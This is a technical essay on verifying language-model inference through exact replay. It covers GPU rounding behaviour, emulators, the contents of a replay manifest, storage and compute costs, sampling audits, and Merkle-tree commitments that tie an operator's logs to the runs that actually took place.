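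True randomness appeared only in some models with weights compressed to integers. A kernel must convert these weights back to floating-point numbers before using them, a step called dequantization, and some dequantization kernels add their partial results atomically. Tests on Qwen3-8B show that the kernel causes the randomness, not the compression itself. Repeated runs agreed under one compression method, AWQ. With another method, GPTQ, they agreed when vLLM used a kernel called Marlin but diverged when Cankaya turned Marlin off, which made vLLM fall back on a kernel with atomic additions. He traced the same problem in Kimi-K2-Thinking, a large Chinese model, to the dequantization of its 4-bit weights.

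### The five items

If a model uses no floating-point atomic additions, Cankaya concludes, an auditor can reproduce its results from five items:

1. the GPU product
2. the exact weights, in the compressed form that the operator deployed
3. the way the operator divided the model among GPUs, separately for prefill and decode
4. the software versions and any custom kernels
5. the batch size at each forward pass

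The log also records the temperature and the other sampling settings. The first four items rarely change while a server runs, so the only value logged continuously is one integer per forward pass.

Some changes in conditions did not affect the computation. Under pipeline parallelism, where each GPU holds several complete layers, the number of GPUs made no difference because they only pass finished results along. Updating NVIDIA's CUDA software from version 12.8 to 12.9 changed nothing on the A100, but updating from 11.8 to 12.1 altered the vectors between layers by 1 to 5 percent. One can't tell from version numbers alone which updates will change the computation, so it is safest to record every version.

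Changing the batch size did not always change the results either. In prefill, texts longer than about 4,000 tokens gave the same bits at every batch size, apparently because the matrices were already so large that the library always used the same kernels. In decode, neighbouring batch sizes such as four and five sometimes gave identical results, but this became rarer as the text grew.

An auditor who has the same GPUs and software can rerun the model under the recorded conditions. On other hardware, the difference between the chips can hide a false entry in the log. When Cankaya replayed A100 runs on an H100, the wrong attention software produced differences 5 to 10 times as large as those caused by the hardware alone. A wrong batch size increased the hardware differences by only 3 to 8 percent, too little to detect. An auditor without the original type of GPU has to imitate its arithmetic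 in software to check the batch size.

### Inferring a tensor core's arithmetic

Badash and colleagues worked out the undocumented rounding of NVIDIA's tensor cores. Their system, Hawkeye, sends small matrices of carefully chosen numbers to the chip and compares the output with what each possible design would produce.

One test finds the order of addition. A tensor-core instruction adds 16 products to a running total. Hawkeye sets some of these 17 numbers to huge values that cancel out and makes the rest tiny. It then repeats the calculation with the chosen numbers set to zero. If the chip adds the chosen numbers together first, they cancel and both calculations give the same result. Otherwise, some of the tiny numbers are lost to rounding when added to the huge ones, and the results differ.

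On Ampere chips such as the A100, the only group that passed this test was the running total and the first eight products. The chip therefore adds these nine numbers first, then adds the other eight products to the result. Hopper chips such as the H100 add all 17 numbers in a single step.

Another test adds 1, −1 and a very small number, so the correct answer is the small number. On Ampere, the test returned 2<sup>−24</sup> correctly but returned zero for 2<sup>−25</sup>. It also returned zero for three quarters of 2<sup>−24</sup>, which ordinary rounding would have turned into 2<sup>−24</sup>, so the chip evidently cuts off extra digits without rounding.

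From such tests Badash and colleagues reconstructed the procedure for a group of numbers:

1. The chip multiplies each pair of inputs exactly.
2. It finds the largest exponent in the group and shifts all the other values to line up with it.
3. It cuts off any bits that the shift has pushed out of a window of fixed width.
4. It adds what remains as integers.
5. It converts the total to a 32-bit floating-point number, again cutting off surplus bits.

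Integer addition is exact, so the order of the numbers within a group doesn't affect the sum. An emulator only has to put the same numbers in each group.

Hawkeye's software imitation matched the hardware on all 100,000 random multiplications of 16 × 16 matrices, but it is slow. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices took 41 to 53 seconds on an Apple laptop processor. At that rate, the matrix multiplications for a 4,000-token text in a model the size of Qwen3-4B would take about three hours. Badash and colleagues left attention and complete models to later work.

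### Emulating a complete forward pass

Cankaya built an emulator that covers the whole forward pass of Qwen3-4B and runs entirely on ordinary processors. It uses the same kind of tensor-core model, based on measurements by two other research groups, with a window of 26 bits for the A100. He also had to reproduce several sources of rounding outside the tensor cores.

GPUs compute exponentials, reciprocals and square roots with special circuits whose answers are approximate and can be off by up to two units in the last binary digit. The same input always gives the same error, so Cankaya ran the instructions on real hardware for every possible input and stored the answers in lookup tables. The table for exponentials takes up 4 gigabytes.

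The emulator also has to compute long sums in the same steps as each kernel. A tensor core aligns new products with the running total, so the size of that total determines which bits the chip cuts off at the next step. FlashAttention-2, a widely used attention kernel, complicates this by rescaling its running totals whenever it moves to a new block of text. In one place, the compiler had merged a multiplication and an addition into a single instruction, which rounds once instead of twice, so the emulator had to round once there too.

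Finally, emulation requires knowing which kernel the GPU ran. PyTorch uses cuBLAS, NVIDIA's closed-source library, for matrix multiplication, and cuBLAS contains many kernels. Cankaya found no obvious pattern in which kernel it selects, but he could query the library for the kernel it would use with given matrix dimensions. He recorded the results in a catalogue for each GPU product and assigned every kernel to one of four orders of addition.

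The emulator reproduced the feed-forward block exactly on the A100, L40, L40S and H100. In the attention block, all 71 million numbers compared were identical for a text of 4,000 tokens. A full pass through all 36 blocks on an A100 also matched for texts of 32 and 250 tokens.

The emulator's one known remaining gap is that it doesn't model nvjet, a family of proprietary kernels that cuBLAS sometimes uses for short texts on the H100. At 100 tokens, 37.9 percent of the numbers from one matrix multiplication were wrong. Modeling the wrong kernels also caused errors on the L40. When the emulator followed the kernels of CUTLASS, NVIDIA's open-source library, but the GPU used cuBLAS, up to 71 percent of the numbers from a multiplication differed at 256 tokens, typically by one or two units in the last digit.

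The published emulator results also cover only texts processed in one pass, as in prefill. Models write their answers in the decode stage, which uses different kernels. Nothing suggests that these kernels are harder to imitate, but an emulator for them still has to be built and tested. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* calls the emulator a proof of concept that nobody has optimised for speed. Cankaya still expects random sampling to keep the cost of audits manageable.

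### Reconstructing cuBLAS

*Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) recovered the order in which cuBLAS adds numbers for a much wider range of matrices. The method uses a sum whose entries are all zero except for 1,024, −1,024 and a value so small that adding it to 1,024 changes nothing. If the small value is added to 1,024 before −1,024 has cancelled it, the result is zero. Otherwise, the result is the small value.

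One of their examples is a sum of 576 terms on a GB300, a recent NVIDIA chip. The small value stays at position 0, and the pair of large values moves along the list. When 1,024 is at any position from 1 to 191, the result is zero. From position 192 onward, the result keeps the small value, so the kernel must start a separate partial sum there. After that, the result is zero only when 1,024 is at position 383 and −1,024 is at 384, because the two are in different partial sums and cannot cancel until the kernel combines them. The kernel has therefore divided the list into three parts of 192.

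cuBLAS has only a limited number of ways to run a multiplication, and it reports which one it would choose, so this doesn't have to be repeated for every possible matrix. Yang and colleagues identified the order of addition for each method and stored the results in a table. They then wrote their own kernels from the table and compared them with cuBLAS on 110,813 random matrix shapes in FP16 on the GB300, with ten sets of inputs per shape. The outputs were identical for 110,753 shapes.

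The other 60 exposed a bug in cuBLAS. For some very long sums, the library leaves out the last few terms. If every input is 1 and the sum has 8,648 terms, the library returns 8,640. Which sums lose terms depends on the GPU and the library version. PyTorch's usual matrix multiplication doesn't use the faulty code, so most language models are unaffected. An exact replay of a program that does use it would have to leave out the same terms.

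The reconstruction worked equally well on the H100, where the faulty code belongs to the nvjet family, so the gap in Cankaya's emulator can probably be closed. Yang and colleagues' kernels run on a GPU and were tested on the same type of chip as the original, so the hardware supplied its own rounding. A replay on an ordinary processor would have to combine their table with a model of the tensor core. For attention, they offer only a theoretical description.

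### Whether batch size is enough

In Cankaya's tests, changing the tokens of the other requests in a batch never changed the numbers computed for a request that was kept the same. This is what one would expect if the way kernels compute depends only on the dimensions of the matrices, since each request has its own rows and the values in one row are not used in the sums for another.

Batch size doesn't always determine those dimensions, however, because servers often process one new token for some requests and part of a long prompt for others in the same forward pass. According to a footnote in Cankaya's paper, the log must then also record which requests were in prefill, which were in decode, and how long each one was. The record for such a pass is a short list instead of a single integer. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* leaves out this qualification.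 Request lengths can matter in practice, as with the Gemma attention kernel described earlier, which depended on the longest text in the batch.

Mixture-of-experts (MoE) models, which include most of the largest recent ones, are a harder case. The feed-forward half of each block consists of many separate networks, called experts, and a small router sends each token to a few of them. Each expert processes the tokens it receives from all the requests in a batch together. The number of tokens it receives, and therefore the dimensions of its matrix multiplication, depends on what other users wrote.

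Cankaya ran three MoE models repeatedly with contexts of about 120,000 tokens and got identical probabilities each time. But a repeated run sends the same tokens to the same experts, so this doesn't test the effect of other users' text. His emulator covers only dense models, in which every token passes through the same weights. He read the Transformers code for Qwen3's MoE layers and concludes that extending the emulator to them would need no new kind of arithmetic. That is probably right, but the code multiplies each expert's tokens separately, and cuBLAS chooses kernels by matrix dimensions. Two batches of equal size could therefore get different kernels if the router distributed their tokens differently.

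vLLM avoids this by using one kernel for all experts. Sharma and Datta (2026), in *RaMP*, explain how it selects the kernel's settings. A tuning program tries the possible settings at 18 batch sizes, from 1 to 4,096 tokens, and saves the fastest for each. The server then uses the entry closest to the current batch size, on every GPU. Two other common kernel libraries, DeepGEMM and FlashInfer, also go by batch size alone. With this software, the total number of tokens in the forward pass should indeed be enough to fix the settings.

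This may not last, because the method wastes time when the router distributes tokens unevenly. In one forward pass of Qwen3-30B on eight GPUs, the busiest GPU received up to twice the average load in some layers, and the least busy received less than a third of the average. Sharma and Datta's system therefore has each GPU select its kernel settings after routing, based on how many tokens each of its experts received. Models ran up to 1.11 times as fast as they did with the best standard alternative, so operators have a commercial reason to adopt something similar.

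According to Yang and colleagues' analysis, most of the settings that RaMP adjusts, such as the size of the blocks into which a kernel divides its output, don't affect rounding. Split-K does, and it is among the options for large matrices. If the available settings round differently, another user's words can change the bits of a reply. The operator would then have to log which settings each GPU used in each layer. Qwen3-30B has 48 MoE layers, so eight GPUs make 384 choices per forward pass, each from six options, and the record fits into about 150 bytes. Alternatively, the operator could save whole batches, as Cankaya also suggests, and the auditor could recompute the routing, but this would require processing the text of every user in the batch.

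The order in which the model adds up the experts' outputs can matter too. Zhu (2026) tested this in *From Expert Reduction to Behavioral Divergence* by running DeepSeek-V4-Flash on an ordinary processor. The model sends each token to six experts. At one layer, Zhu tried all 720 orders of adding their outputs while keeping everything else fixed, and got ten different continuations of the text. In a similar experiment with a Chinese prompt about a phone call from a friend, some orders led to a story about layoffs and others to one about hiring.

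These results come from rounding schemes that differ from the model's own. Under the scheme that matched the original arithmetic, changing the order of addition had no effect in any of the 192 runs. This is probably because the model rounds each expert's output to 16 bits but adds the outputs in 32, which is precise enough to add six such numbers exactly. Zhu also did not measure how often the order varies on real servers. A log should still record the order and precision of this sum, because a different kernel could use arithmetic in which the order changes the result.

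Small numerical errors are a bigger problem when replaying an MoE model than a dense one. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers (2025)* notes that a tiny numerical difference can change which experts the router selects. The token then goes through different weights, and the replay no longer produces even a close copy of the original activations. Operators can avoid many of these problems with batch-invariant kernels. vLLM's *batch invariance* page lists some MoE models among those its developers have tested, although they skipped the comparison between prefill and decode for one of them.

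### One unrecorded component

A reader of *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* objected that exact replay demands much more than it appears to. The mathematical libraries, the communication between GPUs, the automatic tuning and every custom kernel must all be reproducible at the same time, and a single exception breaks the match. Much of the code is closed vendor software, and any update could change the results without warning. Operators would have to freeze their software or keep testing it indefinitely, and this burden would give them a reason to move serious work to unmonitored machines.

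Cankaya replied that ordinary inference software is already deterministic under fixed conditions, which anyone can check by repeating a run. He added that developers such as DeepSeek are moving toward determinism for their own reasons. The critic accepted this for inference but not for training.

The reply works better for randomness than for conditions that nobody thought to record. Yang and colleagues mention one such condition, the version of the GPU driver. Some kernels are only partly compiled when they reach the machine, and the driver finishes compiling them when the program loads, so a driver update can change the results of an unchanged program. Cankaya's list of software versions does not include the driver, although it would be easy to add.

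Automatic tuning is another potential gap, but it affects some operations much more than others. Yang and colleagues found that all 6,304 tuned versions of one matrix-multiplication kernel returned the same bytes, while 2,720 versions of an attention kernel fell into 266 groups with different results. They also wrote a program that examines compiled kernels and certifies which ones will give identical results. It made no false matches among 51,152 versions on the GB300. An operator could use it to restrict automatic tuning to versions that don't change the bits.

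Software updates are a problem mainly for emulators. An auditor with the right hardware can keep the old software and rerun it, but an emulator may need new code whenever a kernel changes. For example, PyTorch's normalisation kernel adds numbers in an order that varies between versions.

An auditor cannot tell from a failed match which component caused it. While building his emulator, Cankaya found that errors from separate causes roughly add up, so each correction reduced the remaining difference. This makes it feasible to find a missing condition if the operator cooperates, but a dishonest operator could blame every mismatch on a forgotten setting. Replay would therefore have to succeed routinely on honest runs before an auditor could treat a failure as evidence of cheating.

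## What must be logged and recomputed, and what it costs

The record needed to replay an average request exactly takes up about 14 kilobytes, while storing even one type of activation from the same run would take several gigabytes. But the auditor then has to repeat the computation, and a single missing entry in the record can invalidate the result.

### The fields of a replay manifest

Verma distinguishes a run record, which lists the settings of an experiment so that others can repeat it, from a replay bundle, which adds a trace of how the server handled each request. Exact replay needs the bundle. A setting such as "continuous batching" describes how a server forms its batches but doesn't reveal the size of any particular batch. Verma's list and Cankaya's five items, together with the tool records that software agents need, give the following manifest:

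| Field | What to record | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights version | A hash of the exact file in the deployed number format, and of any extra weights that customise it | The auditor may rerun a different version of the model |
| Tokenizer and prompt template | Hashes of both | The same text may turn into different tokens |
| Prompt | The exact bytes, and the tokens they became | Instructions or dates that the software added are lost |
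| Software | An image of the whole software environment, including drivers, custom kernels and compiler settings | Another kernel may add numbers in a different order |
| Hardware layout | The GPU product, the number of GPUs, and the division of the model among them in prefill and in decode | Tensor cores round differently, and partial sums combine differently |
| Cache history | Which stored keys and values the server reused, and which run computed them | The replay continues from slightly different keys and values |
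| Batch record | The batch size at each forward pass, the request lengths in mixed passes, and the places where the server cut long prompts into chunks | Kernels may split their sums differently |
| Random state | The sampling settings, the seed and the position of the random number generator | The auditor cannot check how the operator chose the tokens |
| Tool results | The exact data that each tool returned, in order | A second call to the tool may return something else |
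| Output and check value | The generated tokens, and a hash of activations from late in the run | The auditor has nothing to compare the replay with |

The weights, tokenizer, software and hardware layout stay the same for long periods, so a server can record them once and put only a hash in each run's manifest. A name is not enough, because websites that distribute models let the owner replace the file behind a label such as "main". Verma recommends an automatic check that rejects any run whose record relies on such a label.

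People often neglect to record which software served the model. Verma cites a 2026 survey by Pape and colleagues, who found about 9,000 machine-learning papers whose authors had run language models themselves. Only about 36 percent of the papers that released no code named the serving software. Changing only the serving software changed one model's score on school maths problems by up to 16.6 percentage points, partly because the programs had different default settings.

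Recording these values adds almost no overhead while the server runs, but restricting them can slow the server substantially. In one of Verma's tests, a server lost 38 percent of its throughput when it had to launch each GPU operation separately instead of using its normal prepared sequences.

An auditor can recompute the activations without the random state, because the log already contains the output. At each step, the auditor feeds the logged token into the model instead of drawing a new one. Engineers call this teacher forcing, and Cankaya used it to compare decode runs. The auditor needs the random state to check whether the operator drew each token from the model's probabilities or picked among plausible tokens to pass a secret message. Logging the seed is enough if every request has its own random number generator. If requests share one, the numbers a request receives depend on how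 many the others have already drawn, so the log must also record the generator's position.

A tool's answer also enters the model as tokens, so the token log is enough to replay the model's part of the run. Checking that those tokens match what the tool returned requires the raw answer, because a share price or web page may have changed by the time the tool is called again. Nakajima's system stores each answer under the tool's name and a hash of the arguments. If an agent requests the same share price twice, both calls have the same key, so a manifest for exact replay should also number the calls.

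The batch record is unnecessary when a model serves one request at a time. *Causal Agent Replay* reports that a local model used this way replays exactly from a fixed seed. On a shared server that uses speculative decoding, a small model proposes several tokens and the large model checks them in a single pass. The number of proposed tokens affects the dimensions of that pass, so the log has to include the number of tokens the large model rejected as well as the number it accepted.

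Sometimes an auditor can recover a missing value by trial and error. If the log lacks one batch size and the server's maximum is 256, the auditor can try all 256 values and see which one reproduces the hash. But a 600-token answer takes about 600 forward passes. If all their batch sizes are missing and the only hash comes at the end, there are 256<sup>600</sup> combinations to try. A hash at every pass would let the auditor search one pass at a time, with at most 256 trials each.

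### How an earlier request affects a later one

The cache history is the entry most likely to be incomplete, because it can include events from long before the run. Many requests begin with the same text, such as an operator's standing instructions to the model. With prefix caching, the server keeps the keys and values for this text and reuses them whenever another request begins with the same tokens.

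Suppose request A starts with 3,000 tokens of instructions, which the server processes in two chunks alongside four other requests. Request B arrives later and starts with the same 3,000 tokens, so the server loads A's stored keys and values and starts computing at B's token 3,001. B's remaining tokens attend to the stored entries, so their activations depend on how the server chunked and batched A. If the auditor recomputes all of B under the conditions recorded for B, the replay can fail even if those records are correct. A may also have reused entries from an earlier request.

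Conversations depend on their own past in the same way. When a user sends a second message, the server can reuse the keys and values of its first answer, which it computed token by token in decode. If it has deleted them to make room, it processes the whole conversation again in prefill, which rounds differently. The bits of the next answer can therefore change depending on whether the user replies after a minute or an hour. Servers often have to delete entries. In Verma's example, one H100 running Qwen3-14B has room for the keys and values of 245,088 tokens, or 29 conversations of 8,192 tokens each.

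Turning on prefix caching changed the text on 30 to 52 percent of prompts in Verma's tests of three models. The tests don't show whether the stored values caused the first difference or whether the server also switched kernels. *Vosti* describes a more direct comparison of next-token scores computed from an empty cache with scores computed after another request had filled it. In vLLM's ordinary mode on Llama-3.1-8B, only 3 of 14 pairs matched in every bit. Caching hardly affected accuracy in Verma's tests on maths problems, where between 1.1 and 2.0 percent of answers went from right to wrong and a similar share went from wrong to right.

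Operators have good reason to keep the cache. When 40 questions shared a prefix of about 3,000 tokens, the cache cut the average time per question by a factor of 5.4 to 8.3. On another workload it raised throughput by 74 percent, but it gave no benefit when identical prompts were already in one batch.

The manifest must therefore record which run computed each reused block of keys and values. To replay B, the auditor first recomputes the shared 3,000 tokens under A's conditions and then continues under B's, without replaying the rest of A. For very common instructions, the operator could archive the keys and values themselves. On Llama-3.1-8B they take 128 kilobytes per token, or about 390 megabytes for 3,000 tokens, and one copy would be enough for every request that used it.

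*Vosti*'s proof covers reused keys and values, so the manifest can leave out the cache history. The system uses hashes to find stored entries that might fit a new request, but compares the tokens themselves before reusing anything. This prevents two different texts with the same hash from sharing keys and values.

### The size of a stored trajectory

Interpretability researchers, who study how a model's activations produce its behaviour, do store activations on a small scale. Desai, Huang and Zhu (2026), in *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models*, give the sum for a model with 80 layers and vectors of 8,192 numbers, the dimensions of Llama-3.1-70B. With two bytes per number, one vector per layer comes to

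80 × 8,192 × 2 = 1,310,720 bytes

for each token. A text of 1,500 tokens takes up 1.97 gigabytes. Their software captures three types of activation (the output of the attention half, of the feed-forward half and of the whole block), which makes 5.9 gigabytes. A token from a vocabulary of about 128,000, by contrast, fits into 17 bits.

| Amount of text | Tokens alone | One activation type | Three activation types |
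|---|---|---|---|
| One token | about 2 bytes | 1.3 megabytes | 3.9 megabytes |
| 1 million tokens | about 2 megabytes | 1.3 terabytes | 3.9 terabytes |
| 2 trillion tokens | about 4 terabytes | 2.6 exabytes | 7.9 exabytes |

Two trillion tokens is roughly the daily traffic Cankaya cites for OpenRouter, a marketplace that routes requests to many companies' models. Those models vary in size, so the last row illustrates scale and is not an estimate for any one operator. One activation type for one day would fill about 87,000 hard drives of 30 terabytes each, while the tokens would fit on a single drive.

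The largest research collections are much smaller. Google DeepMind stored about 110 petabytes of data to produce Gemma Scope 2, a set of interpretability tools for its Gemma 3 models, according to Open Source For You's *Google DeepMind Open Sources Gemma Scope 2*. An operator producing 2.6 exabytes a day would reach that amount in about an hour.

Even three activation types are only a small part of the internal trajectory. In Qwen3-4B, Cankaya checked about 67,000 intermediate numbers per token in each block, 26 times as many as in the vector that passes from one block to the next.

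We can estimate the size of an average manifest from the same traffic statistics. OpenRouter's average request in late 2025 had about 5,400 prompt tokens and 600 response tokens. At 17 bits each, the tokens take up just under 13 kilobytes, and a two-byte batch size for each of about 600 decode passes adds a little over one kilobyte. The request lengths needed for mixed passes add little, because a request in decode grows by one token per pass and the server only has to record when requests join or leave.

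### Archiving weights, software and hardware

Every replay requires the weights used at the time, so the operator has to keep each version it has deployed. At two bytes per weight, a model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes. The largest DeepSeek-V4 model, with 1.6 trillion weights, takes up 3.2 terabytes, or less in a compressed format. If an operator deployed a new version of the larger model every week, the saved weights would take up about 170 terabytes after a year. A log of two trillion tokens a day would take up about 1.6 petabytes over the same period, so storing the weights would add only about a tenth to that.

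An operator may have more model versions than releases. It may serve one model in several number formats, each with its own rounding, and customers may have their own small sets of extra weights. The archive for replaying training differs because it includes intermediate copies that no user ever ran.

An operator can keep a software image indefinitely at little cost, but it won't keep thousands of old GPUs in working order just for audits. A few machines with each type of GPU would be enough for occasional replays, and an emulator could replace them when they fail.

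### Storing some layers and recomputing the rest

The options between storing everything and storing only the tokens rely on the residual stream, the vector at each position that passes from block to block, with each block adding its results. A layer's keys and values are fixed functions of this vector. In *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recomputed them from stored vectors on six models of up to 4 billion weights, and every bit matched. On Gemma 3-4B, one vector takes 5 kilobytes per token, while the keys and values for all layers take 136 kilobytes. In layers that attend only to a limited stretch of text, the keys also depend on the token's position within that stretch, so the record must include the position.

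Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AnchorKV*, extend the idea to a range of settings. Their software stores the residual stream at every *s*-th layer and recomputes the layers between. For a model with *L* layers, vectors of *d* numbers and *b* bytes per number, the storage per token is

*M* = ⌈*L*/*s*⌉ · *d* · *b*

where the brackets mean rounding up. In the 80-layer example with *s* = 10, the software would store the vectors that enter layers 1, 11, 21 and so on up to 71. That is eight vectors, or 131 kilobytes per token. An auditor interested in layer 37 would load the vectors that enter layer 31, for every token up to the one in question, and run seven layers instead of 37.

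At two trillion tokens a day, this still comes to about 260 petabytes daily. Larger spacings reduce storage further, but at the largest, *s* = 80, the archive stores only the vector that enters the first layer. Storing that vector adds nothing to the token log, because the model looks it up from the token's number.

Li and colleagues designed AnchorKV to free GPU memory from idle conversations, so it has to store less than the KV cache. Storing the residual stream at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B takes 256 kilobytes per token, twice as much as the keys and values, so AnchorKV saves memory only if it skips layers. In an audit, if a replay fails, the auditor can compare the stored vectors with the recomputed ones to find the stretch of layers where the difference arose. A hash of each vector would work just as well and takes 32 bytes instead of 16 kilobytes.

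Li and colleagues tested 12 models, on ordinary processors, NVIDIA GPUs and Huawei's Ascend chips, and the reconstructed keys and values matched the originals bit for bit on all 12. In those tests, both the original run and the replay processed the text in one pass, called prefill. Li and colleagues warn that the results can change if the original run instead generated the text token by token.

Researchers also save space by keeping only a sample of the activations. Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026), in *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, studied how the hidden states of several models change while they solve 1,500 problems in programming, mathematics and logic. Their public archive of about 3 terabytes covers five layers per model and every tenth token. In the 80-layer example, the same sampling would reduce storage by a factor of 160, to about 16 petabytes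 a day. This works when the researcher knows the question beforehand, but an auditor who later needs the activations behind a particular word would have a nine in ten chance of not finding them.

Compression offers limited help. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) describes software that rounds stored activations to eight bits and then compresses them further. This cut storage by a factor of up to 3.6, with a reconstruction error of 12.5 percent. For a training run on 300 million tokens from a model with one billion weights, the stored activations fell from about 20 terabytes to around 4. A 3.6-fold reduction would still leave more than 700 petabytes of the daily 2.6 exabytes, and the rounding destroys bits that an exact comparison needs.

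Draye and colleagues also compared storage with recomputation. Their training program reads the same activations many times, and after enough reuse, storing them is faster than recomputing them. For audits, it makes more sense to recompute the few activations that matter, because nobody will ever look at the activations of most runs.

### Repeating decode and the cheaper prefill pass

The prompt is easier to replay exactly than the response, because the original run processed it in prefill and the auditor can do the same. To replay the response, the auditor has to repeat every decode pass in order, each at its original batch size, unless the serving system ensures that prefill and decode give identical results.

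The other places in the batch can hold dummy text of the right length, except perhaps in mixture-of-experts models. But a GPU still has to process the dummy text, so replaying one response from a batch of 64 takes about as much work as replaying all 64. An emulator can add numbers in the same order as a GPU does for a batch of 64, but compute only the request under investigation.

A single prefill pass over the whole response would be much faster, but on ordinary serving software it seldom gives the same bits as decoding. In the *Vosti* tests of vLLM's default mode on Llama-3.1-8B, the scores from prefill and decode matched at only 53 of 384 positions. A deterministic mode, SGLang with Triton kernels, passed every test of batch size and chunking on the same model but matched at 3 of the 384 positions.

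The differences can be large enough to change the output text. When Li and colleagues split the same computation into different chunks, a token's score moved by as much as 1.25. At temperature 1, that changes its odds by a factor of about 3.5 relative to a token whose score stayed the same. A prefill pass also loses evidence. When Cankaya used one to check decode runs on the same type of GPU, he could not detect a false batch size.

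An auditor could still use the less demanding pass to screen many runs for gross errors, such as use of the wrong model, and reserve exact decoding for a smaller sample.

### Random samples

Suppose a fraction *p* of an operator's records are false, and the auditor replays *k* records chosen at random. Each one is honest with probability 1 − *p*, so the chance of finding at least one false record is

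*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>

The total number of records doesn't appear in the formula, so the cost of the audit doesn't grow with the operator's traffic. Cankaya proposes a sample of 3,200 sequences a day. If 0.1 percent of records are false, the sample will include at least one of them with probability 0.96. A sample ten times as large gives the same probability when 0.01 percent are false.

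| Share of false records | 3,200 replays | 32,000 replays |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.96 | almost 1 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.27 | 0.96 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.0032 | 0.031 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.0000032 | 0.000032 |

The formula holds only if the draws are independent, and Cankaya's sample consists of 50 batches of 64 sequences each. If the operator falsifies whole batches, the auditor has effectively made only 50 draws. With 0.1 percent of batches false, the chance of detection falls from 0.96 to about 0.05. The auditor can avoid this by choosing 3,200 sequences from different batches. This takes no extra computation with an emulator, but on GPUs the auditor would have to replay a whole batch for each sequence.

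The amount of computation follows from a standard estimate of two operations per active weight and token (an active weight is one that the model uses for that token). For a model with 100 billion active weights and sequences of 6,000 tokens, the sample requires

2 × 10<sup>11</sup> × 3,200 × 6,000 ≈ 3.8 × 10<sup>18</sup>

operations. This is about a hundred-thousandth of what OpenRouter's daily traffic would require on such a model. Cankaya calculates that three large server processors, each running at 60 percent of its peak speed, could do the work in a day. At the upper end, for 32,000 sequences of 100,000 tokens, he gives about 275 processors. That figure assumes full speed, and at 60 percent it would be about 460.

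The upper estimate is also low because it leaves out the multiplications between tokens in attention. By Cankaya's own rule of thumb, these take more computation than the feed-forward half once a text has about three times as many tokens as each of the model's vectors has numbers. With vectors of 8,192 numbers, this happens at about 25,000 tokens, unless the model uses a form of attention that needs less computation.

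Cankaya estimates that emulating the GPU's rounding multiplies both figures by at least ten. So far, a factor of ten is only a goal for optimised software. Hawkeye runs about 3 billion operations a second on a laptop, and at that speed the smallest daily sample would take about 40 years. But an operator that runs hundreds of thousands of GPUs could easily pay for a few thousand processors.

### Rare events and targeted replay

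Random sampling deters an operator from falsifying a noticeable share of its records. Repeated audits will eventually catch an operator that keeps cheating at a low rate. If one record in a million is false, a daily sample of 3,200 has a 0.3 percent chance of including a false one on any one day and about a 69 percent chance over a year.

If an event happens only once, the auditor has no second chance to sample it. If one run among a billion helped someone design a weapon, a sample of 3,200 includes it with probability 0.0000032. To have an even chance of including it, the auditor would have to replay half a billion runs. Even then, if the operator had logged the run honestly, the recomputed numbers would match the log and the replay would not flag it.

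Something else has to bring such a run to the auditor's attention, such as a police investigation, a user's complaint or a program that monitors the model's output. Replaying it then takes little compute. A request of 6,000 tokens on a model with 100 billion active weights takes 1.2 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations, a little over a minute for one of Cankaya's processors, or about 12 minutes with tenfold overhead. An operator could even store the activations of suspicious runs immediately. If monitors flagged one in 10,000 of the roughly 330 million daily requests that OpenRouter's figures imply, storing one type of activation for all the flagged requests would take about 260 terabytes a day.

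But monitors miss things, and an investigation may begin months or years after the event. The operator therefore has to keep the manifests of all runs for that long, including the great majority that nobody will ask about. A year of tokens at OpenRouter's scale fits on about 50 large hard drives, so storage is not the obstacle. The operator also has to keep users' conversations, every version of the weights, and some means of reproducing the old hardware's arithmetic. If the operator erases the record of an old request, it may lose the conditions under which the server computed keys and values that thousands of later requests reused, which would make exact replay of those requests impossible.

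## Showing that the log matches what actually ran

A successful replay shows only that a log is consistent with itself. The replay succeeds if the model named in the log produces the logged answer from the logged prompt, even if the operator ran something else at the time and invented the log a month later. To tie a log to a real run, the auditor needs evidence from the time of the run, and some of it must come from equipment the operator doesn't control.

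### Commitments and hash trees

A commitment is a short value, usually a hash, that fixes data without revealing it. When a run ends, the operator commits to the manifest by hashing it and sending the hash to the auditor, who can't recover the conversation from it. If the auditor later selects that run, the operator has to produce a manifest with the same hash. Finding a different manifest with that hash is practically impossible, so the operator can no longer pass off an edited record as the original.

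The operator must commit to its logs before it learns which runs the auditor will check. Otherwise, an operator that promised an expensive model but served everyone a cheaper one could wait until the auditor named the day's 3,200 samples, run the expensive model on only those prompts, and produce flawless logs. Committing first means it would have to forge every record by running the expensive model on all its traffic.

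A hash tree, also called a Merkle tree, reduces a day's commitments to a single value. With four manifests whose hashes are *h*<sub>1</sub> to *h*<sub>4</sub>, the operator sends only

root = H( H(*h*<sub>1</sub>, *h*<sub>2</sub>), H(*h*<sub>3</sub>, *h*<sub>4</sub>) )

To open the third manifest, it hands over that manifest, *h*<sub>4</sub> and H(*h*<sub>1</sub>, *h*<sub>2</sub>), and the auditor checks that they hash together to the root. Doubling the number of manifests adds one hash to this proof. For 330 million requests, the proof takes 29 hashes, less than a kilobyte.

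The same tree structure can cover the model and the computation. *TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which the commitment for a run combines the root of a tree over the weights, the root of another over the model's structure, hashes of the input and output, and details such as the device type and kernel versions. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which the operator commits to the whole trace of a run, then reveals a few entries along randomly chosen paths from the output back to the input. This takes milliseconds, compared with minutes for a full cryptographic proof, but a single check is more likely to miss a false trace. The method therefore suits repeated audits of an operator that faces penalties if caught.

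### A fingerprint of the computation

A commitment to the manifest shows when the operator wrote the record, but not whether the record is true. To check that, the auditor needs the hash of late activations that Cankaya suggests storing with the record. He would hash the vector at the last layer and last token of a long text. A changed prompt or different weights would almost certainly alter that vector.

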